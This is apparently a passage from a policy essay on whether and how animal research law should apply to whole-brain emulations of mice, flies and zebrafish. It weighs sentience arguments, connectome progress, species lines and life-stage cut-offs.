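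He also described how Adrian Owen's group questioned unresponsive patients in a brain scanner. The researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around their house for "no", and some patients produced the same patterns of activity as healthy people. Nobody can give a mouse emulation such instructions, but researchers can read the activity of every neuron in it. They could stimulate its pain pathways and compare the response with recordings from living mice. A poor match would be strong evidence that the copy was not faithful, but the comparison could not settle whether a faithful copy feels.

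Unlike an emulated animal, an emulated person could say that something hurt. For a similar reason, Chomanski (2022) suspects in *Sims and Vulnerability* that consciousness may be even harder to detect in animal emulations than in human ones.

Birch's rule has another gap when nobody has tested the original animal. Penaeid shrimps are on the Sentience Act's list because they are decapods, but Birch considers them only an investigation priority. An emulated penaeid shrimp would have no profile to match under his rule. Sandberg's principle and a tripwire based on the Act would still apply.

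Sandberg's principle is also broader because it covers every mental property, not just sentience. In a review essay, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some philosophers deny that consciousness is either necessary or sufficient for moral status. On that view, an emulated mouse with goals of its own might deserve protection even if it felt nothing.

Both philosophers, though, would require more than the label "mouse" to protect a program. In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg defined an emulation as a model "so faithful to the original" that its internal causal structure is essentially the same. Birch's rule applies only to complete emulations, which excludes the digital sphinx even if it walks well. A tripwire based on species alone would treat a crude model of a mouse like an excellent one.

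### From rat to vole, and from mouse to file

Animal law already extends protection from tested species to untested ones, for example from rats to voles. Rats and voles inherited their pain nerves, brainstem and cortex from a common ancestor, along with thousands of chemical details that nobody has listed. If one of those details is essential to feeling, voles almost certainly have it too, so the law can protect them without anyone identifying it.

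An emulated mouse contains only the features that its makers knew about, could measure and thought worth the computing time. If feeling depends on something they left out, the emulation does not feel. It is therefore much safer to infer that voles feel because rats do than to infer that an emulated mouse feels because real mice do.

The case for protecting a copy looks stronger when compared with the law's extension of protection across distantly related species, such as rats and hagfish. Their last common ancestor lived roughly 500 million years ago, and their brains have diverged a great deal since. A good emulation would match one particular mouse, neuron for neuron. The emulated mouse has a better claim to protection than a living hagfish if organisation is what matters for sentience, but a weaker one if living tissue is what matters.

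Descent can also mislead, because lineages lose traits. Many cavefish have no eyes, although their ancestors could see. Birch told 80,000 Hours it is entirely plausible that sentience arose separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. If it did, descent is little help in comparing these groups. The case for octopus sentience rests on the animals' behaviour and the organisation of their brains, not on their kinship with rats. Anyone persuaded by it has accepted that a brain organised very differently from a vertebrate's can feel. That is only a step towards functionalism, because octopus brains, unlike emulations, are made of living neurons.

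Researchers can compare a copy with its original more closely than they can compare two related species, because every neuron in a faithful emulation of a mouse has a counterpart in that mouse, whereas most neurons in a rat have no exact counterpart in a vole. But these comparisons show only that the copy works like the original.

Every animal tested for sentience has had both a brain's organisation and living cells, so animal experiments can't show whether the organisation alone is enough. This doesn't matter for the vole, which has both, but it does for a mouse emulation, which has only the organisation.

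### Whether feeling requires life

In the January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If Seth is right, an emulation that is not alive cannot suffer, because sentience requires consciousness.

In Seth's account, a brain's main function is to keep its body alive. It constantly predicts signals from inside the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and acts to keep them within safe limits. Emotions and moods come from this regulation, which is why they feel good or bad. Every cell, including each neuron, also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding itself from its own chemistry, which computers don't do. If Seth is right, the word "living" in the 1986 Act marks a real difference between the mouse and its copy, and doesn't just reflect Parliament's failure to foresee such copies.

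A defender of emulation could propose simulating the rest of the mouse too, including its heart, blood and metabolism. Seth replies that a simulation of a thing usually isn't the thing. Just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, a simulated metabolism wouldn't keep anything alive.

The standard answer is that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated calculator does add. Seth accepts this, because adding is a computation. The two sides therefore disagree about whether consciousness is more like arithmetic or more like weather, and neither comparison can settle that. Seth says that even the most detailed brain emulation would be conscious only if consciousness is a matter of computation.

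Timing gives Seth another reason for doubt. An algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, while a living brain can't pause. Suppose each step of a mouse emulation covers a tenth of a millisecond, and a laboratory runs one step a day. One second of simulated pain would take about 27 years. A functionalist has to say that the mouse feels an ordinary second of pain, spread over those 27 years. Seth thinks that experience flows, and that a sequence of steps leaves this out. The functionalist's conclusion is strange, but it could still be true, as many strange claims about time are.

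Seth's simplest evidence is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all of it also evolved and contains carbon, and nobody has yet had a faithful emulation to compare it with. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's 2025 paper, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence* (2025), considers hybrids of evolved and engineered material and concludes that researchers are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

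Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that he holds a minority view. He also thinks nobody should try to create conscious AI, partly because he might be wrong.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who also ties consciousness to biology, defends a narrower position. According to lecture notes from Sorbonne Université, he wrote in March 2026 that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could not differ in whether they are conscious, and he called the opposite view "substrate fetishism". So his doubt about emulations must be that they don't do the same things inside. The 2025 paper cites him for the point that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing all affect how neurons work, so non-living replacements would behave differently. His position leaves more room for emulation than Seth's because his objection is partly about engineering.

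### The wrong kind of hardware

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also counts against emulations on ordinary computers being conscious, but for reasons unrelated to life. According to the theory, consciousness depends on a system's cause-effect structure, roughly how its physical parts together constrain one another's past and future states. Seth notes in the 2025 paper that, under this theory, functional organisation does not determine whether a system is conscious.

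In a mouse's brain, a neuron can act directly on thousands of others while they act on it and on each other. An ordinary processor simulates neurons one at a time, using the same circuits to fetch, update and store the numbers for each. The program describes how the mouse's neurons affect one another, but the causal structure of the chip is much the same as when it runs a spreadsheet. Findlay and colleagues (2024), whom Seth cites, worked through an example in which a very simple computer exactly simulated a small network. The two had different cause-effect structures by the theory's measure.

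Under this theory, a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer is no closer to feeling than a crude one. A machine with a separate physical part for each neuron, wired together like the mouse's brain, might feel. Running the same file could therefore cause suffering on one machine but not on another, so a regulator would need to license the hardware as well as the species.

The theory has consequences that many people find absurd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, by its measure, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, and Tononi accepted this. The theory is also very hard to test against functionalism here, because the emulation would behave identically on both machines. Given these problems, the theory is a reason to lower the odds that an emulation on ordinary hardware is conscious, but hardly to zero.

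### Detail finer than the model

Someone who rejects both objections still has to decide how much of the brain a copy must include. Birch concedes that sentience might depend on events too small to affect behaviour. But a copy that reproduces all the behaviour might well be sentient anyway, so he concludes that "we should not run that risk".

Eric Mandelbaum, whose criticisms Chomanski reports, suggests that consciousness might arise from how brains convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model that stops at the level of whole neurons would not reproduce it. Seth's 2025 paper gives examples of what such a model leaves out. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products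 of their own metabolism. A model without metabolism would lack the spikes this causes, which other neurons in a real brain receive.

Examples like nitric oxide are a bigger problem for a surgeon replacing neurons with silicon parts than for a programmer simulating them. A silicon neuron would have to work with real nitric oxide, whereas a programmer can simulate the gas with extra computing. These examples show that a faithful copy would take a lot of resources, but they don't show that it would feel nothing.

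Seth argues that if a model needs fine biophysical detail to work properly, that suggests something other than computation matters in the brain, which weakens the functionalist's position. A functionalist can answer that a complicated computation is still a computation. But if the computation has to include the brain's biophysical details, it is harder to maintain that the mind is like software that can run on any hardware.

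Sentience might also require much less detail than a model of single neurons. Birch told 80,000 Hours that recreating the general type of computation, such as a global workspace, might be enough even if the details were quite different from a brain's. In that case, a rough model could become sentient well before its makers started to worry.

Researchers can investigate part of this question. Engineers design bridges without quantum mechanics because they can predict the large-scale behaviour of steel without it. Seth describes new measures of whether the same is true of brains. If knowing the chemistry inside neurons doesn't improve predictions of which neurons will fire next, a modeller can leave it out without changing the pattern of firing. The measures wouldn't rule out chemistry that matters only to feeling, but a regulator could use them to check whether a model had left out anything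 that affects the brain's activity.

### Putting numbers on it

The objections bear on different parts of the inference from animal to copy, and a simple calculation keeps them apart:

chance that the emulation is sentient = chance that the original is sentient × chance that organisation at the modelled level suffices × chance that the model captures that organisation

Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Doubts about whether flies or hagfish are sentient lower the first chance. Seth's rainstorm argument and integrated information theory lower the second, and missing chemistry usually lowers the third. No chance can be greater than one, so a copy can never inherit a higher chance than its original has. Birch similarly told 80,000 Hours that sentience is more likely in an animal than in its emulation.

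The figures below are invented for illustration. The modelled level is the neuron-by-neuron organisation of the brain, including its chemical signals and its plasticity.

| Model | Original is sentient | Organisation suffices | Model captures it | Emulation is sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude mouse model | 98% | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Faithful fly model | 40% | 40% | 80% | 12.8% |
| Faithful mouse model | 98% | 40% | 80% | 31.4% |

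Species matters when the models are equally good, since the faithful mouse model is much more likely to be sentient than the faithful fly model. But the faithful fly model is about 16 times as likely to be sentient as the crude mouse model. A threshold that covered only vertebrates would require a licence for the crude mouse model but not for the fly model.

This ranking holds for any chance above zero that organisation suffices, because that chance is the same in every row and changing it changes all the results in proportion. If someone who mostly agrees with Seth put it at 1% instead of 40%, the crude mouse would fall to 0.02% and the fly to 0.32%, still 16 times as high.

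Changing either of the other two numbers can reverse the ranking. Someone who thinks living flies have less than about a 2.5% chance of being sentient should worry more about the crude mouse model. The mouse model would also rank above the fly if its makers improved it until it had about a one-in-three chance of capturing the organisation that matters.

Coarse organisation might be enough, as Birch suggests. Suppose the 40% in the table consists of a 10% chance that coarse organisation is enough and a 30% chance that the full neuron-by-neuron organisation is needed. Suppose also that the crude mouse model has a 30% chance of having the right coarse organisation and still a 2% chance of having the full one. Its chance of sentience is then 98% × (10% × 30% + 30% × 2%), or about 3.5%, which is more than four times as high as before but still well below the fly's.

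The calculation covers only inherited sentience. A model could develop feelings that its original never had, for example after heavy modification or training, and only direct tests could detect them. The calculation also treats equal chances of mouse pain and fly pain as equally serious. If a mouse's pain is more than 16 times as bad as a fly's, the crude mouse is the bigger worry after all.

With those exceptions, a species label is most useful for ruling out sentience. If an animal is very unlikely to be sentient, so is any copy of it, and a regulator can reasonably spend less time on emulated worms than on emulated mice. But if the original is likely to be sentient, a regulator can infer little about a copy until somebody has checked how good the copy is.

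## Where the legal line falls in the order in which brains are being simulated

The most advanced whole-brain models are of the fruit fly, which neither the Directive nor the Sentience Act covers. The larval zebrafish is probably next, and both laws cover it. The two animals have about the same number of neurons, but a regulator who copied either law's species line would require a license to emulate the zebrafish and not the fly.

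### Seven animals

The FlyWire project traced 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain. A six-day-old zebrafish has about 140,000, according to *Fish Fire&Wire*, Janelia's web page about its mapping project with Harvard and Google.

The close match is partly luck, because neuron counts depend on the method. Zanichelli and colleagues give the larval zebrafish about 100,000 neurons. In *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, Raji and Potter (2021) dissolved fly brains and counted the cells instead of tracing them in images, and found an average of 199,380 neurons. A rule that applied above 150,000 neurons would cover a fly by their count but not by FlyWire's.

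Other insects have far more brain neurons. A worker honeybee has about 810,000 and a cockroach 1.2 million, according to the article *Arthropod spatial cognition*. These counts are weak evidence about who can suffer. The same article describes a wasp with only 215 brain neurons that have a nucleus, and tiny insects like it still fly, mate and search for hosts. But the counts refute one defence of the vertebrate line, that fish have bigger brains than insects.

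The makers of the zebrafish map disagree somewhat about how finished it is. Google Research calls it the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, while Janelia calls it a draft, which is taking proofreaders about 35 person-years to correct. The team also recorded the activity of the same fish's neurons during several behaviours before slicing its brain, so modellers can compare the brain's wiring with its activity. Outside laboratories can already request the data, on condition that they submit no papers before December 2027. Someone could therefore be running a whole-brain zebrafish model long before a regulator reads about it in a paper.

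A second zebrafish dataset, from Harvard University, contains 187,053 cell bodies from the brain, spinal cord and ganglia of a seven-day-old larva. The dataset is open to other researchers, who can trace the neurons that interest them.

| Animal | Neurons | Source of the count | Connectome, late 2026 | Whole-brain modelling | Law covering the living animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300, whole body | Zanichelli and colleagues | Complete, from several worms | Incomplete; a leading model has 136 neurons | Neither |
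| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 | FlyWire | Complete for both sexes | Several models running | Neither |
| Honeybee (worker) | About 810,000 | *Arthropod spatial cognition* | No complete map | None from a complete map | Neither |
| Larval zebrafish | About 140,000 | Janelia | Draft of the whole brain | Single circuits; forecasts of brain activity | Both, though the Directive only once it feeds itself |
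| Decapod | Perhaps 100,000 to 1 million | Usual arthropod range in *Arthropod spatial cognition* | No complete map known | Small circuits | Sentience Act only |
| Octopus | About 170 million brain cells | Andrew Crump, of the LSE review team | No complete map | None from a complete map | Both |
| Mouse | 63 to 70 million | Zanichelli and colleagues | About 0.2% of the brain in 2025 | Parts of the cortex | Both |

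The male fly's brain map was the largest yet when Google Research announced it in September 2026, so nobody had published a complete map of a brain as large as a honeybee's, let alone an octopus's or a mouse's.

Researchers chose these animals for practical reasons. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, and fly geneticists can switch individual types of neuron on and off. The fly also suits this method of modelling because, as Mineault points out, wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does and varies little from fly to fly, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. A good wiring map should therefore be more useful for modelling a fly than a mouse, and the first faithful emulations may be of animals that the law does not protect.

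### When the crab and octopus lines would start to matter

The cost of mapping a brain gives a rough idea of which animals will come after the zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at roughly $100 a neuron in recent zebrafish work, down from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project. At $100 a neuron, a honeybee's brain would cost about $81 million to map, a mouse's between $6 billion and $7 billion, and an octopus's about $17 billion. These figures are crude, because prices are falling and a mammal's neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

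If these estimates are even roughly right, the cephalopod line would apply to very few emulations for years. It could matter sooner if somebody mapped a newly hatched octopus, which would be cheaper than mapping an adult. Teams mapping the zebrafish brain avoided most of the expense by using larvae. An adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons, a hundred times as many as Zanichelli and colleagues report for the larva.

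The decapod line could matter sooner. If a crab's brain falls in the usual range for arthropods, mapping it would cost between $10 million and $100 million, which a large research funder could afford. But crabs lack the genetic tools and large research community that flies have. If no one maps a crab's brain, adding decapods to a rule on whole-brain models would make no practical difference.

For decades neuroscientists have simulated one small part of the decapod nervous system, the few dozen neurons that move the muscles of a crab's or lobster's stomach. A licence requirement for "any simulation of a decapod's nervous system" would cover all of this work, and it is unclear what harm that would prevent.

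### Does the evidence justify leaving insects out?

A respectable scientific view supports drawing the line at vertebrates. Birch's 2024 book, as summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals*, sets out five positions on the anatomy that sentience requires, from narrowest to widest. The first limits sentience to primates. The second includes all mammals, the third adds birds and other animals whose brains have something that does the cortex's job, and the fourth includes every animal with a vertebrate midbrain. The fifth holds that invertebrate brains can also support sentience, using different structures.

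The Directive's line doesn't match any of these. If sentience needs a vertebrate midbrain, the law should cover zebrafish and leave out octopuses. If other structures can support sentience, octopuses may be sentient, but so may flies, and anatomy alone doesn't separate them. Justifying a law that covers octopuses but not insects would then require showing that the evidence of sentience is weaker for insects.

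The evidence for pain in insects was weaker than the evidence for crabs when Smith reviewed it in 1991, but such a gap is much harder to show now. According to Crump, adult flies and cockroaches each scored six in the 2022 review by Gibbons and colleagues, compared with five for true crabs. Both scores count as "strong evidence", so the extra point is no reason to think a fly is more likely than a crab to feel pain. It does, however, remove any reason to treat the crab as obviously different.

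Insects with lower grades also match animals that the law covers. Gibbons and colleagues found that bees, wasps and ants met three or four criteria, which counts as "substantial" evidence. Squid and cuttlefish, which the Directive protects, have the same grade. Beetles met only two criteria, as did spiny lobsters, which the Sentience Act covers.

However, Birch and Crump worked on both reviews, so the similar results don't come from two independent groups.

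In one experiment that supports the case for bees, Crump and colleagues offered bumblebees four feeders, two of them uncomfortably hot. The bees avoided the hot feeders when all four held equally sweet sugar water, but often used them when the hot ones held sweeter water. The LSE review rated no comparable result for true crabs above low confidence.

The blog SelfAwarePatterns, which is sceptical about insects and crustaceans, doubts that such trade-offs show much. An animal may be weighing a reward against a harm, or the smell of the reward may be overriding its urge to flee. The blogger also reports checking the studies behind striking headlines and often finding the behaviour less impressive. The objection is good in general but fits the bumblebees badly. They remembered which feeders were hot and used that memory in choosing, so a smell overriding a reflex can't be the whole explanation.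 A bee may still do all this without feeling anything, as Adamo argues about insects generally.

Birch co-authored the 2022 review but has doubts about the evidence on pain. In the blog's account, his book concludes that a focus on pain "does not serve insects well", partly because insects so often carry on after terrible injuries. He looks instead at signs of moods, attention and working memory, but admits that none of them settles whether insects are sentient. People, for example, are not always conscious of what their working memory holds. He still counts adult insects as sentience candidates, because each line of evidence makes sentience more probable. If an emulated fly can suffer, pain may not be the main way it does so, and an inspector who looked only for signs that it was guarding a wound could miss its suffering.

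Hundreds of scientists and philosophers have taken a similar position by signing the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo launched in April 2024. The declaration finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapods and insects. The signatories consider it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect these animals.

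The Declaration contains no new data, and people who disagreed with it had no reason to sign. It is also not independent of the LSE work, because Birch was involved in both. Its grouping is still interesting because it separates mammals and birds from all other animals and puts the zebrafish with the fruit fly. The vertebrate line separates these two animals, which matter most for brain simulation, although the signatories saw no difference in kind between them.

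A stricter standard of evidence than a realistic possibility could still exclude insects, but it would also make crabs and squid, and perhaps fish, hard to include. Parliament protected fish in 1986, before anyone had written either list of criteria.

### What else shaped the list

The government's process explains much of why the Sentience Act stops at decapods, even if the evidence doesn't. The bill at first covered only vertebrates, and the government asked the LSE team only about cephalopods and decapods, so insects stayed out. Crump has since made the case for insects at an internal Defra seminar.

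Crump attributes the beetles' poor score to a shortage of studies, and he knows of no convincing evidence that any insect fails a criterion. But there are about a million insect species, far more than there are decapods, and protecting them all based on evidence from flies and cockroaches would be a very large extrapolation.

This objection hardly applies to brain simulation. The fly has both a finished connectome and a high score largely because thousands of laboratories study it. The insects people simulate will tend to be the ones they know best, so a regulator could name flies and bees without addressing the other million species.

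The Animal Sentience Committee expects economic interests to be a factor in any decision about widening animal law, and says discussion of some insects and arachnids is gathering momentum. Protecting living insects could be very expensive, because farmers spray them and companies breed them for food. Birch wants protection for farmed insects and research into what pesticides do to them. SelfAwarePatterns thinks this would take an enormous shift in American opinion.

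A government could easily afford to review fly emulations even if it can't afford to protect insects from pesticides, because so few people work on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 with neighbouring fields included.

The estimate leaves out hobbyists. The fly connectomes are public, and a single graphics processor can run an insect-sized nervous system. The hobbyists whose simulated flies played video games needed no laboratory or grant. A rule on fly models would also apply to them, though most would never hear of it.

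### Three places to draw the line

Suppose a country requires a licence to run a whole-brain simulation of any animal on its list. It adopts Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The country could use the Directive's list, the Sentience Act's list, or the Sentience Act's list with insects added.

| Line | Known models caught now | Cost if the line is too narrow | Cost if the line is too broad |
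|---|---|---|---|
| Directive: vertebrates and cephalopods | None | Nobody reviews insect or decapod emulations that may suffer | Licences for fish and mouse models that feel nothing |
| Sentience Act: adds decapods | None | Nobody reviews insect emulations that may suffer | As above, plus delays to any future crab model |
| Adds insects | The 2024 fly model, Eon's fly, the untrained fly model and perhaps some hobbyists' flies | Nobody reviews emulated worms | Licences for harmless fly models; some researchers go back to living flies |

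The first two lines don't apply to any known zebrafish or mouse model because the models are too incomplete. The closest is a program that forecasts activity across a zebrafish's brain. It was trained on recordings of about 70,000 neurons, probably 70% to 80% of the total, and has no body or surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a model of about 3,000 neurons that help a fish hold its gaze, and a simulated fish called simZFish. The simZFish team put the simulation's controller into a robot, which held its position in flowing water using only vision.

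Dropping the 90% requirement would bring all of these under licensing, along with simulations of small patches of mouse cortex. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly's brain. The licensing office would then spend its time on simulations of parts of mouse brains, while simulations of whole fly brains would need no licence.

Any rule like the 90% one would have to specify which neuron count to use, because published counts for the fly differ. The 2024 model has 127,400 neurons, which is 91% of FlyWire's count, so its makers would need a licence. By Raji and Potter's count that is only 64%, too few to require one.

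The Directive and the British Acts exclude human beings because other laws protect people. Emulation rules that copied either list word for word would require a licence for an emulated zebrafish but not for an emulated person, so the drafters should delete the exception. No emulated person exists, but Zanichelli and colleagues report feasibility tests on large computer clusters that approached the scale of a human brain, with much simplified neurons.

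At present, a legal line that covers too few species probably does little damage, because the fly models it excludes meet none of the eight criteria with high confidence. That will change if the models become faithful. Overlooking an emulation could then do more harm than overlooking a fly, because the emulation's owner can run thousands of copies and leave them on.

A line that is too broad could also increase the suffering it is meant to prevent. A strict rule on simulated flies would give researchers a reason to go back to living flies, which need no licence and are more likely to feel something than any copy of them. Requiring a licence for a simulated zebrafish gives them little reason to go back to the animal, because they need a licence for a living zebrafish too.

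That argument is more about how strict the requirement should be than where the line belongs. On the evidence, any line that includes crabs should also include insects. For the current crude fly models, a brief notification to the regulator would be enough. A full licence makes sense only for a model good enough that someone could reasonably worry about it.

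## Life-stage rules and unfinished simulations

Animal research law can exclude the early life stages of a species it covers. A zebrafish is a vertebrate from fertilisation, but European researchers can experiment on it without a licence until it is about five days old. Brain simulations raise the same issue because they are unfinished for most of their development. A regulator who required a licence for an emulated zebrafish would have to decide how much of the fish must be simulated before the requirement applies.

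### The stages in the statutes

The European Union's Directive covers larvae once they are "independently feeding" and mammalian foetuses from the last third of their normal development. It covers "live cephalopods" without naming a stage. It doesn't mention birds or reptiles in the egg, so it doesn't cover chicks until they hatch.

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* is wider, protecting birds and reptiles as well as mammals once two thirds of the incubation or gestation period has passed. It protects fish and amphibians once they become "capable of independent feeding", but does not protect cephalopod embryos.

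The Directive might have covered birds in the egg too. Campbell, Mellor and Sandøe (2014), in *How should the welfare of fetal and neurologically immature postnatal animals be protected?*, report that EFSA's 2005 panel saw a welfare risk in the last days before hatching for species whose young hatch well developed. The European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2009), an earlier version of the Directive, referred to embryos and foetuses of vertebrates in general, but the final version refers only to those of mammals. New Zealand protects mammals, birds and reptiles from halfway through their development before birth or hatching.

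### The evidence for the last third

In recital 9 of the Directive, the European Union gives two reasons for covering foetuses. In the last third of development they are at "increased risk" of pain, suffering and distress. Earlier procedures can also cause suffering later, if the animal lives that long.

The evidence for the first reason is weaker than the recital implies. EFSA recommended protecting foetuses in the last third of gestation, but it also concluded, in the summary of its 2005 report, that the weight of evidence was against any consciousness before a foetus is born and breathes air. *Royal Society comments on European Food Safety Authority Report* (Kirkwood, 2006) relays the Royal Society's complaint that this left no clear reason to protect foetuses, and that the report should have been explicit about it.

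*When do Mammalian Young Become Sentient?* (Mellor, Diesch and Johnson, 2010) traces the onset of consciousness through the brain's electrical activity. The brain has no such activity at first. The activity then becomes continuous, separates into two kinds of sleep, and finally alternates between sleep and waking. Mellor and colleagues think an animal is conscious only in that last stage. A lamb's brain reaches the two-sleep stage 75 to 80% of the way through pregnancy, but adenosine and other chemicals keep the lamb unconscious until birth. Mouse pups are born less mature and probably aren't conscious until 10 to 12 days after birth. On this account, European law starts to protect a mouse more than two weeks before it becomes conscious.

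Not everyone accepts the account. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker has argued that the upper brainstem can support a simple kind of consciousness without the cortex, and Campbell and colleagues want regulators to allow for that possibility. In *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing of pregnant livestock animals*, More, Bicout and colleagues (2017) judged it 90 to 100% likely that livestock foetuses in the last third of gestation have the structures needed for pain, but only 1 to 33% likely that they consciously perceive anything through the cortex. The rule is reasonable as a precaution, but it is hardly a finding that foetuses suffer.

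As evidence of delayed harm, Campbell and colleagues cite newborn rats whose nerve injuries did not change their behaviour at the time but made them more sensitive to pain later. They found no equivalent experiments on foetuses. There is better evidence that undernourishment in the womb damages organs such as the kidney and pancreas.

### Why five days for a zebrafish?

The Directive doesn't say when a zebrafish begins to feed itself. Norecopa's *Legislation on fish research* describes day five as a convention, though one based on studies of how the fish develops. The main source is *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments*, by Strähle and colleagues, who looked at the gut, the swim bladder, swimming, food intake and the remaining yolk, none of which concerns the brain directly. By 120 hours after fertilisation, the yolk is running out and most larvae can hunt for the first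 time.

*Becoming Legal Animals*, a blog post by a researcher who visits zebrafish facilities, sets out EFSA's 2005 reasoning for linking independent feeding to pain. A larva that lives independently has to find food and avoid danger. Pain presumably evolved because it teaches animals not to repeat mistakes. So a larva that can feed itself can probably learn from harm, and its circuits for pain may be ready. The blogger thinks this argument isn't conclusive and calls the choice of feeding "above all else practical", because people don't agree enough on any feature of the brain to use it instead. A laboratory vet quoted in the post doubts that a fish feels much different from one day to the next.

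The choice of exactly 120 hours is arbitrary. *Dataset on temperature dependency of zebrafish early development* estimates that larvae kept at 26°C develop almost 20 hours behind those kept at 28.5°C, and the Directive makes no allowance for this. *A novel quinazolinone insulin receptor inhibitor* (2026), a Polish cancer study, used injected zebrafish kept at 26°C, up to the 120-hour limit and without ethical approval. Feeding is also an imprecise marker, since *Delay of Initial Feeding of Zebrafish Larvae Until 8 Days Postfertilization*, by Hernandez, Galitan and colleagues, found that larvae first fed on day eight survived and grew normally. In the United States, an NIH guideline (2026) counts zebrafish as animals after three days when tracking animal numbers.

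The European Commission once suggested a cut-off of 72 hours. The European Animal Research Association (EARA) says that it and the European Zebrafish Society persuaded the Commission that the science behind the idea was wrong. EARA also celebrated keeping millions of larvae out of regulation. The 120-hour cut-off roughly follows sentience, because a larva hunting on day six is a much better candidate for sentience than a day-old embryo. But choosing hour 120 over hour 100 or 140 is mostly a matter of convenience.

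### Looking ahead to the later animal

Article 1(4) of the Directive stops researchers from avoiding the rules by doing the harmful part early. It applies to vertebrates and has three conditions:

1. Researchers use the animal in a procedure before it reaches the protected stage.
2. They are going to let it live beyond that stage.
3. Because of the procedure, it is likely to experience pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm after reaching that stage.

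Suppose a scientist injects a two-day-old zebrafish with a chemical that will slowly damage its nerves. If the scientist kills the fish on day four, the Directive doesn't apply. If the scientist plans to keep it until day ten, by which time it will probably be in pain, the Directive covers the injection on day two. The Directive doesn't cover a harmless injection, however long the fish lives.

The British Act has a similar rule, which also applies to cephalopod embryos. The Act separately covers genetic changes that may cause suffering once the animal reaches the protected stage, even if scientists made the changes before the animal existed.

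### Stages of a simulation

Feeding and gestation have no direct counterpart in software. A programmer could make a virtual larva eat on its first day without changing its brain.

A regulator could instead use the age of the scanned animal, which is easy to check. The zebrafish that Janelia and its partners mapped was six days old, so a five-day rule copied from animal research law would cover models built from that map but not models built from a four-day-old's. But a living larva soon passes five days, while a model of a four-day-old stays four days old unless somebody programs it to develop. The model would therefore remain exempt even if its makers gave it a body, memory and a working pain system.

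A model of a single brain region is more like an early foetus. EFSA's *Welfare insights on slaughter of pregnant animals* says experts ruled out pain in the first two thirds of gestation because the necessary structures develop later. A model that lacks those structures could be exempt for the same reason, but people disagree about which structures pain requires. If Merker is right, a model of the upper brainstem alone could deserve more attention than a much larger model of the cortex.

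A foetus near birth is a misleading comparison for an emulated whole brain without a body, although the foetus also has most of its brain and little contact with the world. A lamb in the womb probably feels nothing because its brain is chemically sedated. A bodiless emulation would lack this sedation unless its makers simulated it.

British law also regulates experiments on protected animals that scientists have made unable to feel. Anaesthetising such an animal or removing its higher brain for an experiment is itself a regulated procedure under the Act. By analogy, a team that removed the pain pathways from a complete emulation would still need a licence, while a team that had never added them might not. The two teams could end up with identical files, so the distinction would be very hard to enforce.

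EFSA's argument about feeding depends on the larva's ability to learn from harm, and a model without plasticity can't learn because its connections are fixed. But an inability to learn is weak evidence of an inability to feel, since people who can no longer form lasting memories still feel pain. A team might also be able to add a learning rule to a finished brain model in days with help from a language model such as Claude, which Minnick and colleagues used to write portions of the code for their fly model.

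Article 1(4) is easier to translate because it depends on what researchers plan to do and what will probably follow. A strict translation would cover early work only if it was likely to make the finished model suffer. It would cover weakening a circuit's inhibition so that the finished model fish has seizures, much as the article covers a harmful genetic change in a living fish, but it would not cover accurately copying the circuit for eye movements.

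A broader translation would cover a whole project from the start if the plan was to run a complete model. This goes further than Article 1(4), because the early work need not harm anything. The argument for it is that building an emulation creates a possible sufferer, whereas the embryo in the Directive would exist anyway. The British Act offers a partial precedent, since it regulates anything done to bring about the birth or hatching of a protected animal if doing so may cause that animal pain.

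Both versions have a weakness because a stranger can download an unfinished model and complete it even after the project ends, whereas a fish killed on day four can't reach day five. The duty would have to fall on whoever completes the model as well as whoever began it.

### A zebrafish project from circuit to whole animal

A European laboratory might plan to simulate a complete larval zebrafish for epilepsy research. The early stages of the simulation could resemble existing models.

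The team might begin with a network like the one in *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neurocomputing* (2026), which has 938 connections and 52 nodes, each representing a type of neuron rather than a single cell. It might then model the eye-movement circuit neuron by neuron. The gaze-holding model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is based on about 2.4% of the brain's volume, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

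The imagined team could build a body next, well before a whole brain. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes simZFish, a simulated fish four millimetres long, with cameras for eyes and motorised joints along its body. It turns to follow moving stripes in a virtual dish. *The embodied brain* (2026) notes that simZFish's makers could alter its control system in ways that are impossible in a living fish. The team would load the full map only after this step, then add plasticity and connect the brain to the body.

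The table applies four possible rules to each stage. The whole-brain rule is the earlier one requiring at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

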